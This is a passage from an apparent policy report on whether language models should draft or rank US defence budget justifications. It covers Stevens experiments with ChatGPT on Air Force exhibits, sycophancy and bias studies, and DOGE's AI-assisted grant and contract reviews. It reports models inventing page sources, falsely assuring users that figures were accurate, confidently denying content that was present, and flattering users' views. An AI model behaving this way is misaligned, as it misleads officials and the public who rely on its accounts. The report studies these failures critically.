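Other simplifications lower the estimate. The calculation treats the 40 per cent time saving in the writing study as a 40 per cent gain in output, but a writer who needs 40 per cent less time can produce about 67 per cent more in an hour. The models in these studies were also weaker than the ones now on GenAI.mil. The real figure could therefore be higher or lower than 17 per cent, and the estimate is useful mainly as a sign that the gain might be large.

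The calculation can't show that a budget office would benefit, because it has no term for the hours staff spend checking a draft or for the cost of a wrong figure in a justification book. Stiles and Netessine listed automated financial management among the possible uses, and the people they interviewed rated generative AI as highly valuable for administrative work, but those ratings are opinions about its potential.

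### Keep models out of judgement

On this view, a model may help find a document or tidy a sentence, but a person should write anything that justifies spending money. The argument combines points from people who were discussing other military work, and some of them would allow more use of models than it does.

Its most distinctive claim is that drafting is part of deciding. Suppose an analyst is explaining why the Air Force needs $40 million for the radar. She gets as far as "new software alone would not solve the problem because" and realises she doesn't know. She calls the program office and learns that nobody has tested the software option. The office now has to run the test or withdraw the request. A model given the same notes would have finished the sentence with something plausible, and the gap might have reached Congress unnoticed.

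The closest published support comes from the US Army War College. In *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, Wilcox and Pfaff (2025) quoted Eisenhower's remark that plans are useless but planning is indispensable. They concluded that if people benefit from planning, removing them from key parts of it will reduce that benefit. They credited the point to an anonymous reviewer, offered no experiment to support it, and were writing about military planning in general.

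One objection is that the justification is often written after the decision. The radar entered the POM months before anyone wrote its R-2a, and the person writing the exhibit may have had no part in choosing the radar. For a program in its fourth year, the analyst may just change the dates. Drafting by hand uncovers little in such cases. The argument for drafting by hand is stronger for new programs, for large changes in cost and for the papers that programmers write before the POM is final. An office could test the argument by having one group of analysts write the justification for a weak program from scratch while another group edits a model's draft. It would then count how many people in each group reported that the case for the program was missing.

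Another worry is that errors are hard to see in fluent text. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, has led safety audits of AI systems. Discussing military decision-making, with safety-critical uses in mind, she argues that models are highly inaccurate where work demands precision, and that having a person check the output "is not always a meaningful mitigation". She says that if a model has drawn on thousands of data points, nobody can sift through them all to see whether its answer is wrong.

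Her argument applies to some budget claims better than others. An analyst can check the radar's $40 million against one line in one database in a minute or two. Her objection fits better with a claim that the radar offers better value than 30 other air-defence projects, which would depend on hundreds of pages. Missing material is also hard to notice, even in simple work. At the Hudson Institute event where Michael spoke, Joe Kochan, who runs a defence technology consortium, said that a government office had installed a language model for security and that it was stripping attachments from emails sent to him. The senders didn't know that the files had been removed. This is one man's account of an email problem, but a summary that left out the radar's main technical risk would fail in much the same way.

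Burke adds that models tend to flatter their users. A general who already wants the radar and asks a model whether it deserves funding may get an excellent case for it. Burke admits that eager subordinates have always done this too. But a subordinate may know about the failed test and mention it, which a model can't do if it doesn't have the test report.

The last part of the case is that someone should be able to answer for a justification. Suppose a committee member asks the Air Force why it rejected the software option. If a person worked through that choice, the service can send that person to explain it. If a model wrote the paragraph and an official approved it because it sounded right, nobody weighed the options. Asking the model again would produce a new explanation, which might not match how it arrived at the original paragraph.

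Rogelberg describes a civilian case from court documents. The Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting office associated with Elon Musk, used ChatGPT to flag federally funded diversity initiatives, and it cancelled a museum's $350,000 grant for replacing its heating and air-conditioning system. A museum that loses a grant this way will want to know who classified the project as a diversity initiative, and why.

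Supporters of wider use reply that officials have always signed papers they didn't write, and that the signature makes them responsible. Their rank does make them responsible, but when an aide wrote the paper, they can call the aide in and ask about it.

A strict ban would also be hard to enforce. Burke cites a study by the AI company Anthropic that found many employees hide their use of AI at work. Now that staff across the department have access to GenAI.mil, a rule against drafting with models might mainly stop people from admitting to it. Congress would then get the same text but be less likely to learn that a model had drafted it.

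### Use models where people can check the work

People who favour conditions think the gain is real but depends on the task. They would use a model where a person can check the output and the office keeps a record of how it got the result. On the radar line, they would let a model find the right exhibit, copy out five years of figures and shorten the R-2a. They would not let it decide which air-defence program should lose $40 million.

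Stiles and Netessine fit this view, although the adopters' figure comes from them. They recommend scoring each process on measures such as mental effort, impact and risk before introducing a model, and letting staff practise first on data that isn't sensitive. The Mack Institute's *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military*, a web summary of their study, advises testing each use with full automation, with people and the model working together, and with no model at all. For a budget office, the test without a model would show whether anyone could still build the radar's exhibit if the portal went down in the week before a deadline.

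Wilcox and Pfaff also favour using language models under certain conditions. They describe a week-long classified war game in May 2025 in which Army War College staff tried Donovan, a commercial planning system that uses generative AI. When asked how long units would take to move, Donovan generated a plausible answer without doing the calculation. The staff found the problem because they had tested the system on realistic work, but the program that paid for the licences couldn't pay for improvements, so the product didn't get better. Newer systems can use a calculator or spreadsheet for arithmetic, so the fault may be out of date. The limit on paying for improvements would matter just as much to a comptroller who found that a tool was misreading budget tables.

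Wilcox and Pfaff's article also contains a small example of conditional use. They disclose in a note that Gemini, accessed through the department's new portal, wrote the abstract and that one of them lightly edited it. They could tell whether the abstract was right because they had written the article. Burke reaches a similar conclusion from his own heavy use of ChatGPT. He finds that it can quickly produce a draft about 70 per cent as good as it should be, but that it is most useful on a draft that is already at 95 per cent. Getting the last five points takes effort and knowledge of the subject.

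The value of a model then depends on the cost of checking:

time saved = time to do the task by hand − (time to get the model's draft + time to check and correct it)

Using a model saves the most time on long documents with few facts to verify, and may save none on short documents full of figures. If checking every claim in Michael's report took 60 hours, the office would still save 135 of the original 200. An analyst could write a summary of the radar's R-2a in 30 minutes. If the model drafts it in two minutes and comparing the draft properly with the original takes 25, the office saves three minutes.

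The weak point of this view is that people often don't check work they could check. An office that turns to a model because it has no time to write an exhibit may have no time to verify one either. Managers can schedule hours for checking and count them in the cost, but they would then have to accept smaller savings than Michael's. Adopters worry that each added condition gives an office another reason to stay in the pilot stage, and Plumb and Horowitz blamed the Pentagon's slow progress partly on excessive caution. That warning seems fair for low-risk work such as searching regulations, but it has less force for a justification that Congress will use to decide whether to spend $40 million.

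### The four questions that divide them

Much of this disagreement is about facts that somebody could establish. The table shows which results should make each side give ground.

| Question | Result that would weaken the case for wide adoption | Result that would weaken the case for keeping models out of judgement | Result that would weaken the case for conditional use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do models get budget figures right? | Drafts made with models contain more wrong figures than staff drafts of the same exhibits. | Model drafts contain fewer wrong figures, even for small programs like the radar. | Errors are so unpredictable that nobody can say in advance which tasks are safe. |
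| Can models rank and justify spending? | Rankings change when someone rewords the question, or the reasons lack evidence. | Rankings stay stable, and experts who don't know who wrote the reasons find them sound. | Models rank so well that limiting them to easily checked tasks wastes most of the benefit. |
| Do human reviewers catch the errors? | Reviewers working to a deadline miss mistakes that would change a funding decision. | Reviewers catch nearly all such mistakes in ordinary working conditions. | Reviewers catch them only by spending as long as they would have spent drafting. |
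| Can Congress and auditors trace a figure or claim? | An auditor can't find the source of a number or tell which text a model wrote. | An auditor can trace each claim to its source and to a person who can explain it. | Keeping the necessary record takes more time than the model saves. |

Favourable answers to all four questions would not persuade everyone. Someone who believes officials owe Congress their own reasoning when requesting public money could accept that a model's justification is accurate, well argued and fully traceable, and still want a person to have written it.

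## Whether models report budget figures correctly

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment at the Stevens Institute of Technology, sponsored by the Commission on PPBE Reform. Buettner and colleagues gave real Air Force budget pages to GPT-4, then the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT. It returned genuine funding figures but often attached them to the wrong year or mistook one part of the program for the whole. OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 several times since the report came out in February 2024, so the results can't show how often a current model makes such mistakes. They still show where mistakes are likely, because much of the trouble seems to come from the layout of budget tables.

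### Five sessions with the same 19 pages

The researchers looked for spending on Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), a plan to link sensors, commanders and weapons across the services. They chose it because it appears in several services' justification books. They used ChatGPT with Ai PDF, a plugin that extracted text from PDF files, and started with a whole volume of the Air Force's research budget for fiscal 2024.

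Buettner and colleagues asked ChatGPT to find and summarize every section of a budget document containing the term "JADC2". It listed ten entries, noted that four of them didn't clearly mention the term, and missed sections that ordinary text matching had found. When the researchers asked about pages 167 to 185, ChatGPT replied that the term didn't appear there. Those pages justify the Advanced Battle Management System, the Air Force's main contribution to JADC2, and the first of them uses the term four times. ChatGPT then offered to write a summary based on what such documents usually contain, which it called "an educated extrapolation". An analyst who accepted would have received a plausible account of pages the software had failed to retrieve. The researchers thought the cause might be an immature plugin or the length of the document.

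They then cut out the 19 pages on the battle management program, which has the program element number 0604003F, and uploaded only those. They asked ChatGPT to summarise the pages, to extract the program's name, number and yearly funding from the tables, and to give the page for each figure. Finally they told it to use the plugin again and answer once more. In the first session it returned seven years of funding, in millions of dollars:

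| 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 262.452 | 237.332 | 500.575 | 815.046 | 951.369 | 721.619 | 711.021 |

All seven figures match the first page of the U.S. Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2023). ChatGPT's accompanying explanation was less reliable. It took a dash under "prior years" as a sign that the program might be new, although the same page describes an office taking charge of it in November 2020.

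ChatGPT's page references also changed. It first placed the figures for 2022 to 2024 on page 1 and guessed that those for later years were on the next page, but a single row on page 1 contains all seven figures. After the researchers told it to use the plugin again, it placed the same three figures on page 17 and described that page with the sentence it had used for page 1. Page 1 is correct. Page 17 may also be correct, because it is part of a breakdown of project costs, and yearly totals were also found on page 16 or 17 in three of the later sessions. But ChatGPT described the page as an overview of the program, which fits page 1 much better than a cost breakdown.

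About a week later, the researchers asked ChatGPT the same questions in four new sessions, closing the browser between them. The table below shows its answers in all five sessions for one figure, the program's fiscal 2023 funding, which was $237.332 million.

| Session | First answer from the tables ($ million) | Answer after using the plugin again ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 237.332 | 237.332 |
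| 2 | 0.000 | 237.332 |
| 3 | 0.000, labelled as one office's share, and 262.452 | 237.332 |
| 4 | 0.000, labelled as one office's share, and 262.452 | No total for 2023 |
| 5 | 262.452 and 237.332 | 262.452 |

The zeros are the figures for an engineering office that got no money from this program element until 2024. The $262.452 million is the program's funding for 2022. In the last session, ChatGPT gave both the right and the wrong figure in the same answer, then kept the wrong one. It stated in every session that it had reported the numbers as the document presented them, so that assurance can't be used to check whether the figures are correct.

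Buettner and colleagues printed these transcripts but didn't analyse the differences between them. They concluded that models like ChatGPT couldn't analyse the full volume of budget material, but they called the summaries of the 19 pages satisfactory and the approach promising. They expected further training on defence material to reduce the variation. Their verdict seems fair for the prose summaries, which gave the 2024 request correctly in all four repeat sessions, but it is too generous for the tables. The question may be partly at fault, since the researchers asked broadly for "financial information" and never for the program's total in a given year.

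### A budget database and an Army-trained model

A companion project at Stevens used a safer design. In *Using Natural-Language Processing and Large Language Models to Restructure DoD Comptroller Budget*, Ramirez-Marquez and Buettner (2024) set out to regroup the justification books into portfolios of related programs from different services. Their software searched the Army, Navy and Air Force books for "JADC2" and collected the text around each match. ChatGPT picked further abbreviations out of that text, and the software searched for those too. The output was a network diagram of connected terms and programs.

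Another part of the prototype answered questions about budget figures. Code extracted the tables for a chosen program element and stored them in a database. As in the Pentagon acquisition office's trial with T5, the model only turned a user's question into a database query, so it couldn't alter the amounts. A dashboard displayed the matching rows as a table or chart.

The stored tables could still contain errors, because some pages in the books were images and the team used character-recognition software to read them, which can misread digits. The team recommended that the services stop putting images in the books. They imagined a new congressional aide using the tool to compare one year's books with another's, but the database held only the Air Force's research volumes for 2024. The search and the dashboard weren't fully connected, and the paper gives no accuracy figures. It reports that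 by spring 2024 OpenAI had phased out plugins and made long documents easier to analyse, so the whole-book failure was outdated within a few months.

The Army tried the specialised training that Buettner and colleagues had hoped would help. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) describes three versions of TRACLM, a small model built after an earlier general model had performed poorly on text full of Army jargon. Ruiz and Sell collected more than 4,300 unclassified Army publications, about 80 million tokens. For the third version, they used a larger model to convert that text into roughly 500,000 questions and answers, then trained TRACLM on a mix of these and 300,000 general ones.

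The three versions of TRACLM scored 31, 58 and 70 per cent on 577 multiple-choice questions from Army courses and the military academy at West Point. Not all of the improvement came from training on Army text, because each version also started from a newer base model. A general-purpose model built on the same base as the third version scored 61 per cent, which suggests that the Army text added several points. Yet Meta's Llama 3, a general-purpose model of similar size, scored 73 per cent without this training. TRACLM had the highest average across all seven tests, with 69 against 66 for the next best model.

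Training on Army doctrine did help with vocabulary. In one exchange, a general model explained Class V supplies as repair parts, while TRACLM correctly identified them as ammunition. Confusing the two in a budget could send someone to the wrong account. But none of the tests required a dollar amount. The software scored each question by checking which answer the model rated most likely, whereas reporting $237.332 million requires finding the right row and generating several tokens correctly. Training on doctrine also doesn't supply this year's amounts, so a model has to read them from the budget documents.

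### How a genuine number becomes a wrong figure

Models can misreport budget figures by getting the units wrong. The Department of Defense's *Exhibit R-1 FY 2024 President's Budget* (2023) gives amounts in thousands of dollars, while the R-2 gives them in millions. The battle management request is therefore 500,575 in thousands and 500.575 in millions. The unit appears only once, at the top of the table. If software splits the table into passages, a row can be separated from that heading, and the model has to infer the unit. Two of the Stevens sessions reported "$80.000" for an amount of $80 million. Choosing the wrong unit makes a figure 1,000 times too large or too small, though an error of that size is easy to notice.

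Years go wrong more quietly. The R-1 has five columns, but the Army's row for basic research has only four numbers, because one cell is blank. Once software has extracted the text, the gap disappears. A model that then matches numbers to columns from left to right gets this, in thousands of dollars:

| Column | Correct reading | Left-to-right reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 actual | 590,078 | 590,078 |
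| 2023 enacted, without supplementals | 635,395 | 635,395 |
| 2023 supplementals | Blank | 635,395 |
| 2023 total enacted | 635,395 | 497,455 |
| 2024 request | 497,455 | Missing |

The misreading adds $635 million that Congress never approved and puts the 2024 request in place of the 2023 total. Checking the sums would reveal the error, because the two parts of the 2023 figure no longer add up to the total.

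That check would not catch the most common mistake in the Stevens transcripts. Page 5 of the R-2 compares the previous budget with the current one. Its column for 2022 lists $268.849 million, then $262.452 million, then an adjustment of −$6.397 million. In three sessions, ChatGPT mistook the first two figures for the 2022 and 2023 funding and reported a decrease of $6.397 million between the years. The subtraction was correct, but the program's funding fell by $25.120 million, from $262.452 million in 2022 to $237.332 million in 2023.

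Text extraction may also explain why ChatGPT kept returning the engineering office's $80 million. In a text copy of the exhibit, that office's three amounts appear next to its name. The amounts for digital infrastructure, which made up more than half of the 2024 request, appear well below their title, after a heading for 2023 plans. If the plugin extracted the page the same way, the office's row was the easiest to find.

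Adding up creates its own problems. The program's 2024 request has four parts:

80.000 + 270.121 + 85.200 + 65.254 = 500.575

Code can do this addition reliably, but the total will be wrong if the code is given the wrong rows. Page 1 lists the same amounts twice, once for the program element and once for its only project, so adding both rows turns $500.575 million into $1.001 billion. The total also depends on which years are included. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported a projection of $3.7 billion through fiscal 2028, which matches the sum from 2024 to 2028. Counting "future spending" from 2025 gives $3.2 billion from the same row.

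Requested and enacted money are easy to confuse because both are true figures for the same program and year. For fiscal 2023 the exhibit gives the original request, the amount after Congress had added and cut money, and the amount expected after a transfer to small-business research:

231.408 + 10.000 − 4.076 = 237.332
237.332 − 7.490 = 229.842

A question about "the 2023 budget" could reasonably be answered with any of the three. The right document may also be hard to identify. In the Department of Defense's *Exhibit R-1 FY 2025 President's Budget* (2024), the column for 2024 shows the President's request adjusted for a continuing resolution. A model that has only this document can't find the final 2024 appropriation, but it could report the figure in that column instead. The Department of Defense's *FY 2024 DD 1414 Base for Reprogramming Actions* lists the printed request beside the amount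 after congressional action. For Army National Guard personnel, these were $9.784 billion and $9.791 billion, a difference small enough to be mistaken for rounding.

A different kind of error occurs when a model misses a passage and confidently states that something isn't there. ChatGPT wrongly denied that pages 167 to 185 mentioned JADC2. In another session it said the 19 pages contained no consolidated summary of the program's funding, although the table at the top of page 1 is one. Ordinary text search is more dependable for finding an exact term such as "JADC2".

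A model can invent a source because it generates page numbers in the same way as any other text, unless the software attaches the number to the passage. ChatGPT invented a location for real figures when it guessed that the later years were "likely on the subsequent page". Models can also invent names. While working on the whole volume, ChatGPT expanded JCO as "Joint Capability Office", whereas Buettner and colleagues' own list gives "Joint Concept of Operations". Both are probably wrong, because the passage concerned air-base defence, where JCO usually meant the Pentagon's counter-drone office.

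A real page number can also mislead if the reader doesn't know which numbering the model used. For example, the page with the program's seven yearly totals is page 1 of the exhibit, page 89 of the printed volume and page 167 of the PDF file.

### What newer tools should fix

Most of these errors have a technical remedy, but each remedy leaves some problems unsolved. The table is based on how the tools work, not on measured results from budget books.

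| Error | What should reduce it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit or year | Retrieval that keeps a table's headings with every row | The passage comes from last year's book |
| Misread rows and blank cells | Newer models that read the page as an image, and code that checks sums | The misreading still adds up |
| Wrong totals | Code that does the addition | The sum includes a wrong or duplicate row |
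| Request reported as enacted money | Retrieval from a document that shows both | The question doesn't specify which one |
| Missing passages | Newer models that accept longer documents | Related programs use other names |
| Invented page or source | Software that attaches the source to each passage | The page is real but doesn't support the claim |

How much error remains after all this has to be measured, and the 2024 studies can't establish that for the models now on GenAI.mil. The department gave no test results with its claim that the portal reduces hallucinations. Tests on company accounts are the nearest civilian equivalent, because they also require a model to find numbers in a long report and calculate with them. A high score on those tests would be encouraging but would apply only partly to military budgets, because company accounts mostly record money already earned or spent, while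 a justification book puts spent, enacted and requested money in neighbouring columns.

A budget office could run a more relevant test itself. It would need a set of questions about budget exhibits, with agreed answers. It would also need to put each question to every model on the portal in several new sessions, since the Stevens answers changed from one session to the next. It should also give the questions to its own analysts, working at their normal pace.

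Human analysts would make some errors too. The battle management exhibit is dated March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, so people almost certainly wrote it. Page 5 repeats a sentence, omits the word "million" from a $55.533 million reduction, and contains the claim that this amount "significantly ramps up funding". One of the Stevens sessions copied the muddled sentence about the reduction into its answer. The program's second line of work is software on page 2 but digital infrastructure on page 4. However, the amounts for the program's four parts add up in all three years, so the mistakes are in the wording rather than the budgeted amounts.

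### Two errors in 400 figures

Even a very accurate model would leave mistakes in a long document. Suppose, for illustration, that it gets 99.5 per cent of figures right and that a draft contains 400 of them. If errors are independent, meaning that one mistake makes another no more likely, then:

average number of errors = 400 × 0.005 = 2

chance of no errors = 0.995⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

About one draft in eight would have no errors, and about one in three would have three or more. For a 95 per cent chance of an error-free draft, the model would need to get 99.987 per cent of figures right, or make about one error in 7,800 figures. An accuracy that sounds excellent for a single question can therefore be poor for a justification book.

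In practice the errors probably wouldn't be independent, because figures in the same table share a heading, a unit and a source. Suppose the 400 figures sit in 20 tables of 20, and the model's only errors come from misreading 0.5 per cent of tables in full. The average is still two errors per draft, but the chance of a clean draft is now 0.995²⁰, or about 90 per cent, and each of the remaining drafts has at least 20 wrong figures. A budget office could therefore have to correct a few figures in most drafts from one model, but whole tables in a few drafts from another model with the same accuracy score.

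Running the model several times and taking the most frequent answer may not help, because the same layout can cause errors every time. In their first answers about the tables, three of the five Stevens sessions gave another year's figure, $262.452 million, for fiscal 2023, and two gave the correct $237.332 million, so a majority vote would have been wrong.

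## Whether models can be trusted to rank and justify spending

A model could copy every figure in the radar's exhibits correctly and still give bad advice about whether to fund it. Rankings and justifications depend on what the writer emphasises, and a model's emphasis can change depending on who asks and how they word the request. Nobody has published a test of this on defence budget decisions, so the evidence comes from laboratory experiments, military simulations and two reviews of civilian spending in 2025.

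### Agreement with the person asking

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what a user believes or wants, at the expense of accuracy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites measurements of how often this happens. Fanous and colleagues found that models gave way to the user in 58.2 per cent of cases on medical and mathematical questions, a figure that includes cases where the user was right. In 14.7 per cent of cases, the model abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one after the user disagreed. In another experiment, researchers stated a wrong opinion ("I believe the answer is X"), and models from seven families agreed with it 63.7 per cent of the time on average.

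Those questions had right answers, but funding choices usually don't. A test called ELEPHANT is closer to a funding choice because it covers personal advice. As *PARROT* (2025) summarises it, researchers put 10,404 queries to 11 models, which affirmed users far more often than people did and often endorsed moral claims that contradicted each other. A model that behaved this way in a budget office could tell the Air Force that the radar deserves its $40 million, then tell a comptroller's analyst looking for savings that it doesn't.

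*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training and found some kinds already high in base models, which have had only their initial training on text. Preference training, which rewards answers people prefer and which many researchers have blamed for sycophancy, added little or nothing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, treats the cause as less settled, because the effect of preference training depends on which answers the human raters favoured. Either way, a budget office shouldn't assume that a supplier can remove sycophancy by changing one stage.

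The survey recommends asking the same question with opposite user opinions and scoring agreement separately from correctness. An office could ask about the radar three times: once as a general's favourite, once as a project he wants to end, and once with no opinion attached. It should also vary the wording. *SyPS* (2026) notes that earlier tests typically used one fixed prompt or user profile, so the published rates may depend on the researchers' phrasing.

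### The same question, asked again

*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) tested whether a model gives the same advice twice. The researchers briefed five models on a fictional confrontation between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait, and asked each to recommend a course of action to the President. The models wrote free text instead of choosing from a list. The researchers ran 20 simulations per model. In each simulation, they collected 20 answers to an identical prompt and compared all 190 pairs.

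Their score uses B, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning:

inconsistency = average of (1 − B) over all 190 pairs

The score is 0 for identical texts and about 1 for unrelated ones. To calibrate it, the researchers altered ordinary texts. Replacing words with synonyms gave a score of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17, and changing the meaning while keeping similar wording 0.37. They took a score of 0.25 or more as a sign that two answers differed in substance.

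All five models gave answers that differed in substance, and GPT-4 was the least consistent. One pair of its answers scored 0.73. The first advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs and sending no more personnel for now. Only the second called for $200 million to speed up automated defences for the naval task force, a sum equal to the five-year cost of the radar upgrade.

Some of this variation comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how often the software picks a less likely token. The main experiment used the default of 1.0. When the researchers lowered it to 0.2 on the OpenAI models, the answers still differed from one another more than paraphrases would. They then set it to zero, so that the software always picked the most likely token, and used 20 differently worded versions of the prompt with the same meaning. The answers varied less than in the main experiment,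 but for most models about as much as at 0.2. Even with the randomness turned off, then, two analysts who phrase the same request differently may get different advice.

Models sample their answers the same way in a budget office, where a question such as "where could we find $40 million in air defence?" also has many defensible answers. But the study's scores don't apply there, because it tested five old models, four of them from OpenAI, on a single type of conflict. The scores also measure differences between texts, whereas a budget office would care whether the radar moved up or down a list. Differing answers aren't necessarily wrong, since two sensible advisers might give a president different plans, and the study had no human advisers for comparison.

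Asking narrower questions may partly remedy this. The answers became more consistent when the researchers asked about a specific incident, perhaps because it left fewer sensible responses. Rankings of 30 named programs against stated criteria should also vary less than answers to an open question. An office can check this by running the ranking 20 times and counting how often the radar lands in the bottom ten.

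Changing the model can change the advice. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran three models through 90 simulated conflicts. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. Targeting has little in common with budgeting, but staff on GenAI.mil can choose between models, so an analyst who dislikes one model's ranking can try another and keep the answer that suits the office.

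### Models as graders of proposals

A model that grades proposals may score the writing as well as the project. Laurito and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, had models choose between two descriptions of the same item, one by a person and one by a model. The models mostly chose the model's version. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, recalculated the results from the original counts. The five models picked GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for human judges.

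The preference was weaker for abstracts of scientific papers, which resemble budget justifications more than advertisements do. On average, the five models chose the model-written text about 61 per cent of the time for abstracts and 78 per cent for products. Even the weaker preference could matter in a close contest, where an engineer who writes the case for the radar by hand might lose to a project with the same merits and smoother prose.

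Using a grader from a different supplier probably wouldn't help. Żatuchin, who is affiliated with a university and the company Rankfor.AI, found that models favored each other's writing. Their extra preference for their own text was estimated at 1.9 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero, though the data could reliably detect only an effect of about 3.4 points or more. Żatuchin also cites work in which rewriting answers into one style reduced self-preference by a third to a half. An office could put every proposal into a common format before grading, but that result doesn't show how much the shared preference would shrink.

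In the 27 runs with usable records, the order of the two texts alone decided the result for 8 to 84 per cent of the items, with a median of 40 per cent. Llama 3.1 chose the first text 92 per cent of the time in one run, while GPT-3.5 chose the second about 90 per cent of the time in another.

In a budget office, this could decide which program looks weak. Suppose a model compares the radar with ten rivals and, in four of those comparisons, picks whichever project is listed first. If the radar wins three of the other six on content, it wins seven comparisons when listed first and three when listed second. The remedy is to ask each question in both orders and count a reversal as a tie. For 30 projects, that means 435 pairs and 870 questions, which is manageable for a model but too many for a committee.

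Labels can also bias a model's rankings. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for ranked advice on investments, studies, careers and new companies. AI appeared in 75 per cent of the lists and usually came first when it did. Because that could be good advice, the researchers also asked the models to predict salaries, changing only the job title, and compared the predictions with official records. An AI-related title raised the predicted salary by about 10 per cent, but real salaries in the matched pairs were only 2.7 per cent higher for the AI jobs.

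A radar upgrade with "AI-enabled" in its name might therefore get a more generous estimate than the same upgrade without it. The effect should shrink when the model has the real cost data, which it lacked in the salary test. An office can check for the effect by removing the phrase and asking the model again.

### Two civilian reviews in 2025

The two closest real cases, neither of which involved defence money, come from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). It used models to help review grants and contracts for cancellation.

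In March 2025 two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, began reviewing grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities. McMahon (2026), the federal judge in the resulting lawsuit, reconstructed the process from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*. The endowment's staff had already rated its grants for links to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and related subjects. Fox gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant they had marked "not applicable" and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and fit into 120 characters.

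Fox didn't define DEI, and neither man read the grant applications. Fox submitted 1,162 descriptions, according to the plaintiffs' index of exhibits, published by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026). ChatGPT answered yes for a project on ancient writings attributed to Moses, a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, and the museum that wanted to replace its heating and cooling system. Fortune (2026) printed the reason it gave for the museum: "Improving HVAC systems enhances preservation conditions for collections".

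McMahon suggested that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that the men wanted grounds for cancellation, and supplied them. That would be sycophancy, but nobody tested this explanation. The words "at all" also made the question so broad that a model could answer yes to almost anything about history or culture without being sycophantic. Asking whether each project was unrelated to DEI would have helped separate the two explanations.

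The endowment's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that ChatGPT had written the reasons. He asked Fox to keep any grant whose stated reason showed no DEI component, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused. McMahon concluded that DOGE had made the decisions, without legal authority and in violation of the Constitution. She called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument", according to Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants*, and held that using it did not excuse the government's actions. The government's first official record of the decision did not mention AI.

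DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 from the Biden years. Because it spared so few, ChatGPT probably had little influence on which grants were kept. ChatGPT mostly wrote a reason for each cancellation, so the case is more relevant to drafting justifications than to ranking.

At the Department of Veterans Affairs, DOGE engineer Sahil Lavingia wrote a tool to find contracts the department could cancel. He had no background in government or health care and finished the first version on his second day. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the code and the prompts. The prompts instructed the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, and to flag DEI work and services that the department's own staff could perform. The model also had to judge whether prices were reasonable, without anything to compare them to. It received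 only the first 10,000 characters of each contract.

The model misread the value of about 1,100 contracts and also made poor judgements. It flagged internet service for the department's offices as too far removed from patient care. It recommended cancelling a contract to maintain the ceiling lifts that hospital staff use to move patients, even though it had marked every field for that contract "not found". Lavingia recalled that a colleague had probably complained that an earlier version wasn't aggressive enough. ProPublica found that every prompt clarification made in response to past errors addressed cases where the model had flagged too few contracts. Even a model with no tendency to agree with its users would drift towards their wishes if they corrected its mistakes in only one direction.

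Lavingia said department employees reviewed his list before anyone cancelled a contract, and the department described several rounds of review. Some employees told ProPublica they couldn't see who made the final decisions. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and reporters identified at least two dozen that the department later cancelled, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. The department said it had ended nearly 600 of its roughly 76,000 contracts. At that rate, a random selection of 2,000 contracts would include about 16 that were ended. The department hadn't released a full list, so two dozen is a minimum and the tool's real influence is unknown.

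Both reviews were rushed, and Lavingia had to use an outdated model. A military service's five-year plan takes months and involves more people. But a programmer with a deadline could still easily type "flag anything that doesn't directly support the warfighter", and a model that read only the opening pages might then propose cutting the cooling system that keeps a radar running.

### One set of facts, two papers

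An analyst can get a one-sided paper even from an unbiased model. In a hypothetical example, the file on the radar contains four facts. The analyst asks a model to justify the budget line, then asks it in a new session to find the weakest points in the case. The answers below are invented but typical of what such requests produce.

| Fact in the file | Asked to justify the radar | Asked for the weakest points |
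|---|---|---|
| Base commanders say the old radar loses small drones. | Bases are exposed today. | Nobody has counted how often this happens. |
| Nobody has tested new software on the old radar. | The upgrade avoids relying on an unproven fix. | A cheap test could make the upgrade unnecessary. |
| The design needs a chip that nobody has made yet. | Early funding would secure a place in the production queue. | The schedule depends on a part that doesn't exist. |
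| The contractor can probably use $30 million in 2029. | $40 million leaves room to speed up. | $10 million would sit unspent. |

Both papers could pass a fact-check. The program office asks only for the justification, because its job is to win the money, and sends that paper up the chain of command. The other paper gets written only if someone in the cost-assessment or comptroller's office thinks to ask for it, which is unlikely for such a small budget line. The official who decides then reads a tidy case for the radar and cannot see what the analyst asked for.

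Faster drafting also makes a thorough budget paper weaker evidence of an office's priorities. If Emil Michael's figures for reports to Congress applied to budget papers, a thorough case that once took 200 staff hours would now take five, and an office with 2,000 hours could write 400 of them instead of ten. Spending 200 hours on a case suggested that the office cared about the program. Now that every budget line can have a thorough case, the reader needs another way to tell which programs the office would fight for.

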